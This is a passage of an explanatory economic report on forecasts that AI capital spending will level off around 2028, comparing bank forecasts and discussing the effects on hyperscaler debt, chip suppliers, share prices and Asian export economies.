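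These links also weaken the argument that earnings have kept pace with debt. Some of the hyperscalers' EBITDA comes from selling computing to AI developers, who pay for it partly with investors' money, including money from the hyperscalers themselves. The revenue from these sales is real, but it will last only if the developers' customers eventually pay enough to replace the investors' money.

Competition could make that harder. S&P lists falling token prices among the risks to AI debt, according to EconoTimes. AI companies charge for use by the token, a small piece of text. If the price per token halves, a company must sell twice as many to earn the same revenue. Zandi also sees competition from open models, which anyone can download and run, slowly reducing AI companies' profits.

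Oracle has the lowest credit rating of the five big hyperscalers and is building several data centers for OpenAI. If AI revenue arrives too slowly to support the debt, Oracle will probably be the first of the five to have trouble borrowing.

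## Why would spending level off in 2028, and what would follow?

JPMorgan's strategists expect AI capital spending to stop growing in early 2028 but stay near its record level. Press accounts don't include their reasons. A plateau would help the hyperscalers pay for data centers from their own cash, but it would end the growth that chip suppliers and several Asian economies rely on.

### What "leveling off" means

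东方财富网 reports that quarterly growth in spending would slow sharply by early 2028 and might stop. 中财网 adds that the outlook for the next quarter's spending may at times be flat, but neither describes a fall in spending. 央广网 writes that the industry will probably step on the brakes in 2028, though that image seems to be the journalist's own.

Spending could level off in 2028 either from quarter to quarter or from year to year. The table shows both cases in billions of dollars, assuming spending rises steadily through 2026 and 2027 and reaches JPMorgan's total of $1.4 trillion for 2027.

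| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 150 | 175 | 200 | 225 | 750 | |
| 2027 | 275 | 325 | 375 | 425 | 1,400 | +87% |
| 2028, no growth from quarter to quarter | 425 | 425 | 425 | 425 | 1,700 | +21% |
| 2028, same yearly total as 2027 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 1,400 | 0% |

If companies keep spending at the rate they reach in late 2027, the total for 2028 will still rise by 21%. For the yearly total to stay at $1.4 trillion, quarterly spending would first have to drop by 18%.

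The press accounts describe the first case, but the strategists' $7 trillion total for 2027 to 2031 fits the second one better. In the first case, companies would spend $3.1 trillion in 2027 and 2028, leaving $3.9 trillion for the next three years, or $1.3 trillion a year. Annual spending would have to fall by about a quarter after 2028. The quarterly figures are invented, and a faster start to 2027 would shrink the difference, but with any steep climb during 2027, spending would still have to fall later to match the $7 trillion total.

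### Possible reasons for the slowdown

JPMorgan's strategists think debt markets are nearing capacity, which is the closest JPMorgan comes to giving a reason for the plateau. But 中财网 reports this as the reason companies will use more of their own money, not as the cause of the plateau.

In June, Tarek Hamid forecast that financing would stabilize around 2028 for data centers but not for chips, according to *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia’s favor*. On that view, companies would have most of the buildings they need and would spend more of their money filling them with chips. This may still be part of the strategists' reasoning, since their November note also describes a shift from buildings to computing hardware.

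Morgan Stanley gives two reasons for its own forecast of a slowdown, according to 金融界. Shortages of chips, racks, land, power and workers limit how much faster companies can build. Companies have also built ahead for the demand they expect from 2027 to 2029, so they can't bring much more spending forward. The bank thinks 2028 may be a year of "digestion", when investors care more about which companies earn money from what they have built than about which can build the most.

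If shortages are holding companies back, they will have unfinished projects to spend money on when supplies improve, and spending should stay high. If companies have instead built ahead of demand, they can stop ordering as soon as customers buy less than expected.

Capital Economics, a research firm in London, expects demand to be the problem. Its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, calculated that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify capital spending of over $1 trillion a year, 东方财富网 reported. That means growth of 78% a year for four years if the starting point is 2026. Redwood thinks this is possible, but only if AI replaces existing companies and workers much faster than it has so far.

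### Other forecasts for 2028 and later

Morgan Stanley has published several forecasts for 2028 with different scopes:

- In July it raised its 2028 estimate for Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX by 10%, to about $1.4 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元*. It gave higher chip prices and longer construction times as the main reasons.
- The forecast that worried investors, from the bank's US internet analysts, has growth at four cloud companies falling from about 60% in 2027 to 12% in 2028.
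- In October, another team forecast $1.8 trillion for hyperscalers and AI cloud providers, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed to the $1.6 trillion*, reported. The team's totals include data center leases, about $195 billion of them in 2027.
- The bank's estimate for cloud companies worldwide is $1.6 trillion, a third more than in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *大摩预计明年全球云端支出破万亿美元，存储超一半* (2026).

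Vanguard, an asset manager, charts the analyst consensus for the hyperscalers through 2030. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecasts that US AI investment will rise from 1.8% of the economy in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the reported numbers.

| Forecaster | What it covers | 2027 | 2028 | Growth in 2028 |
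|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, worldwide estimate | Cloud companies | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion | 33%* |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment in the US | 2.5% of GDP | 2.8% of GDP | About 18%* |
| Morgan Stanley, July | Five companies | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 17%* |
| Morgan Stanley, October | Hyperscalers and AI cloud providers, with leases | $1.58 trillion | $1.8 trillion | 14%* |
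| Morgan Stanley, US internet analysts | Four companies | $1.47 trillion | $1.64 trillion | 12% |
| Consensus charted by Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 9%* |
| JPMorgan strategists | AI industry | $1.4 trillion | Not reported | Quarterly growth near zero |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | Higher than 2026 | Lower than 2027 | About -10% |

The growth rate for Goldman assumes that US GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

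JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley may nearly agree about 2028, although JPMorgan looks much more pessimistic. In the example above, flat quarterly spending still gave 21% growth for the year, which is more than most of Morgan Stanley's forecasts. Capital Economics is the outlier because it expects spending to fall in 2028. If spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, a 10% fall would leave it at $900 billion, still above the $800 billion of 2026.

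The consensus also shows a plateau after 2028, with spending of $1.1 trillion in 2029 and $1.2 trillion in 2030. This supports JPMorgan's view only weakly, because companies haven't yet given full figures for 2027 and analysts therefore have little basis for estimating 2030. Apollo's version of the consensus also reaches roughly $2 trillion that year.

Nvidia has suggested that yearly AI spending could instead reach $3 to $4 trillion by the end of the decade, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. To reach that from $1.4 trillion in 2027, spending would have to grow by 29% to 42% a year through 2030. Nvidia would receive much of that money, so its suggestion deserves more suspicion than the banks' forecasts.

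### Zero growth at record spending

Suppliers' sales depend on the level of spending, so their growth depends on how much that level changes. AI investment's effect on GDP growth also depends on that change.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028, plateau | 2028, 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending | $750 billion | $1,400 billion | $1,400 billion | $1,260 billion |
| Change from the year before | | +$650 billion | $0 | -$140 billion |
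| Chip sales, at half of spending | $375 billion | $700 billion | $700 billion | $630 billion |
| Growth in chip sales | | 87% | 0% | -10% |

If spending levels off, chipmakers would still sell as much as in their best year ever, but growth would drop from 87% to zero. That drop is much larger than the further drop in growth from a plateau to a 10% fall.

Companies that sell machines to chipmakers would fare worse. In this example, chipmakers must add enough factory capacity in 2027 to make another $325 billion of chips a year. In 2028 they need no extra capacity, so they would buy machines mainly to replace old ones or to make new chip designs. Machine orders could therefore fall sharply while chip sales stay at their peak.

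Even if total spending is flat, one part can also grow while another shrinks. If the total stayed at $1.4 trillion from 2027 to 2030 while chips' share rose from 50% to 60%, as Hamid thought possible in June, chip spending would rise from $700 billion to $840 billion. Spending on buildings, cooling and power would fall 20%, from $700 billion to $560 billion.

Morgan Stanley's Asian technology analysts also expect spending on AI chips to grow faster than total AI spending in 2028. They base this on suppliers' plans for advanced chip packaging, where they expect capacity to grow by about 50%, from 250,000 wafers a month in 2027 to 374,000 in 2028. The number of chips would grow by less, because newer chips are larger and take up more of each wafer. Customers may also buy less than suppliers are preparing for. If JPMorgan is right about the plateau, some of that capacity could sit idle.

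Nvidia has the most to lose among large suppliers. Morgan Stanley estimates that 91.7% of its 2027 revenue will depend on AI infrastructure, compared with 81% for Broadcom, Lichtenberg reported. In the bank's model, SpaceX and Amazon's cloud business account for 72% of the growth in Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers that year. If either company held its budget steady, much of that growth could end even if the other hyperscalers kept to their plans.

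A leveling off in spending would affect the whole stock market. Morgan Stanley expects sales to hyperscalers and neoclouds to make up 5% of S&P 500 companies' revenue in 2027 but about 25% of their revenue growth. If total revenue were growing by 8%, a plateau in those sales would lower growth to about 6%.

### Why bondholders and shareholders would react differently

JPMorgan's strategists expect a plateau to make the supply of new debt more predictable, which would help credit markets. They also think the lack of growth could make investors uneasy, and that the effect on market sentiment is hard to predict.

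Bondholders receive the same interest whether or not the borrower grows, so they mainly need it to have enough cash to pay them. JPMorgan's June figures imply a shortfall of about $200 billion for the hyperscalers in 2027, with operating cash flow of $900 billion and spending of $1.1 trillion. If cash flow grew by 20% in 2028 and spending stayed flat, the shortfall would shrink to $20 billion. If spending instead grew by 12%, as in Morgan Stanley's forecast, the shortfall would still be about $150 billion.

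A more predictable supply of new debt would also ease the worry about its timing that JPMorgan's analysts noticed in August, as 金融界 reported. Supply might even fall. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest cloud companies to need $90 billion in additional debt in 2028, down from $238 billion in 2026, because it expects their operating cash flow to rise from $739 billion to $1.23 trillion. Companies borrow before they build, so their bond sales could level off well before their spending does.

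Shareholders have paid for expected growth, so they can lose money even if earnings hold steady. Suppose a chipmaker earns $100 billion a year and investors value it at 25 times earnings because they expect rapid growth. If they decide that earnings will stay flat and will pay only 15 times earnings, the company's value falls from $2.5 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Nvidia already trades at 15 times the earnings expected for fiscal 2028, so its shareholders may have priced in much of a slowdown. That would protect them if earnings level off, but not if earnings fall.

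Share prices can also drop long before spending does. In July 2026, the main index of US chip stocks fell by 21%, its worst month since 2008, and South Korea's stock index fell by 22%, according to 凤凰网's *摩根大通预警* (2026). The four largest spenders then increased their capital spending by 22% in the third quarter. Investors who expect a plateau in early 2028 would probably sell in 2027, while the spending boom is still under way.

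In its December 2 market outlook, JPMorgan describes the AI supercycle as far from over and expects strong profits to support shares in 2027, according to 中金在线's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026). That fits the credit strategists' forecast that spending will nearly double in 2027, but it doesn't settle how shares would react as 2028 approaches.

### The effect on the US and Asian economies

AI investment adds to GDP growth only when it rises. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies will invest $581 billion in AI in the United States in 2026. Its forecast implies about $850 billion in 2027 if GDP grows 5% before adjusting for inflation. The increase equals 0.8% of GDP. Imports don't count toward GDP, so if half of that increase went to imported equipment, AI would add about 0.4 percentage points to growth. If investment then stayed at $850 billion in 2028, it would add nothing to growth that year.

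Redwood estimated that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025. If investment stopped rising, growth would fall by about the same amount, and a 10% drop in investment would take off another 0.1 points. Press reports on JPMorgan's note quote only the 0.1 points, which leaves out most of the effect Redwood estimated.

The loss could be larger and more sudden if spending follows JPMorgan's forecast. Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 before it falls, which would spread the loss over two years. JPMorgan's strategists expect spending to rise much more in 2027 than it did in 2025 and then level off, which would concentrate a larger loss in 2028.

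Falling share prices could hurt the economy as much as the leveling off in investment. Redwood expects the S&P 500 to be 12% lower at the end of 2027 than in early November 2026. The rise in share prices over the previous year had added about 0.4% to GDP because households felt richer and spent more, and a sell-off could subtract a similar amount.

Still, Capital Economics doesn't expect a recession. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Stephen Brown, the firm's chief economist for North America, argues that builders would continue projects they had already started, and that technology companies haven't hired enough people for job cuts to do much harm. Redwood also expects AI to raise US productivity by about 1% a year. These arguments are fairly convincing if spending only levels off, since most of it would continue.

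A collapse in AI spending would be more dangerous than a leveling off. Macroeconomists surveyed at the end of November named a collapse as the most likely cause of the next US recession, though when asked about timing, they most often said the recession would start in 2029 or later, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

A plateau would have a larger effect on the Asian economies that make the equipment. South Korea's exports were 62.9% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, and chips and computer equipment accounted for over 80% of the increase, according to 第一财经's *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (2026). Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and mainland China all reported export growth above 20% that month, according to Fortune (2026). Redwood expects slower AI spending to take one percentage point off South Korea's growth in 2027 and to reduce growth again in 2028.

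Chetan Ahya, Morgan Stanley's chief Asia economist, is much less worried. In 凤凰网's *大摩首席经济学家* (2026), Ahya said a dip in US AI spending from $1.4 trillion to $1.2 trillion would be no problem for Asia. Only a collapse to $300 or $400 billion would be a major challenge, and Ahya considers that remote. The two views differ partly because Asia as a whole invests about $12 trillion a year, most of it unrelated to AI, while South Korea depends heavily on two chipmakers.

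The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors economies in Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, modeled a worse outcome. If growth in global AI investment returned to its 2024 level, the region's economic growth could slow to 2.5% in 2027, from a forecast of 4.1% in 2026. That would be its weakest growth since the 1997 Asian financial crisis, apart from the pandemic. But hyperscaler spending grew by 56% in 2024 on Vanguard's figures, so AMRO must either measure AI investment differently or have modeled something milder than a plateau.

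### What could change the timing

Spending can level off while demand for AI is still growing. Morgan Stanley expected in July that five large companies would have about 120 GW of computing capacity in 2028. If companies with that much capacity added 30 GW a year, their capacity would grow by 25% in the first year and 20% in the second. If they needed only 10% more capacity in the first year to meet demand, they would have to build 12 GW instead of 30 GW, or 60% less. A moderate slowdown in demand could therefore make construction fall steeply instead of leveling off.

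Redwood expects spending to stay fairly high even as it declines, partly because companies must replace worn-out equipment. Replacement will matter more in the 2030s than in 2028. If chips last five years, companies in 2028 will be replacing those they bought in 2023, when the hyperscalers' entire capital spending was $154 billion. Replacing everything they bought that year would take only 11% of a $1.4 trillion budget.

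More efficient models and chips could bring the plateau forward, because each answer would need less computing power. Growth in use could offset those savings. Christian Nolting, an investment chief at Deutsche Bank, said the number of tokens AI applications use had risen nearly twentyfold in a year. With a tenfold improvement in efficiency, companies would need twice as much computing power if use grew twentyfold, but half as much if it grew fivefold.

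Two Chinese companies have given early hints of restraint. Alibaba may lower its data center target, and Tencent has begun to weigh how to get more from its AI investment in 2028. Accounts of JPMorgan's note don't mention an announced cut by either company. Both spend far less than the large American companies, so their plans would matter more if Amazon or Microsoft began to discuss similar ones.

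Construction delays could make data center completions level off even if demand didn't fall. Morgan Stanley forecast in October that hyperscalers and neoclouds would add 32 GW in 2027 and 39 GW in 2028, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%*. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reported the bank's November estimate that about 5 GW of US capacity could open a year late, in 2029. If the October forecast didn't already allow for that, the 2028 figure would drop to 34 GW, only 6% more than in 2027. Some of the spending would then move into 2029, prolonging the plateau.

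Financing is the most likely reason for an earlier slowdown. In its market outlook, JPMorgan names tighter monetary policy as the biggest risk for 2027. Morgan Stanley tested how more borrowing would affect companies' ability to pay interest. At Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, combined earnings would fall from about 31 times interest costs to 12 times, still a comfortable level. At Oracle and SpaceX, they would fall from 4 times to 1.8 times. SpaceX is one of the two customers behind most of Nvidia's expected growth, so trouble there could slow the industry even while the strongest companies still had plenty of money.

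Those strong companies could also postpone the plateau. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* points out that large, profitable companies are subsidizing this boom, which protects it from the defaults that ended earlier ones. The same money could sustain overinvestment long after returns become inadequate. Spending would then keep growing past early 2028, but companies would have more unneeded capacity when they stopped increasing it, and spending would be more likely to fall than to level off.

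Goldman Sachs tracks several early signs of a slowdown, including rental prices for AI chips, memory prices and imports of chipmaking machines into Taiwan and South Korea. In August 2026 all of its indicators were near the top of their range since 2022. Those readings make an imminent slowdown unlikely, but they are little help in predicting spending in 2028. If JPMorgan is right, imports of chipmaking machines should weaken during 2027, before the companies that buy the chips report flat spending.
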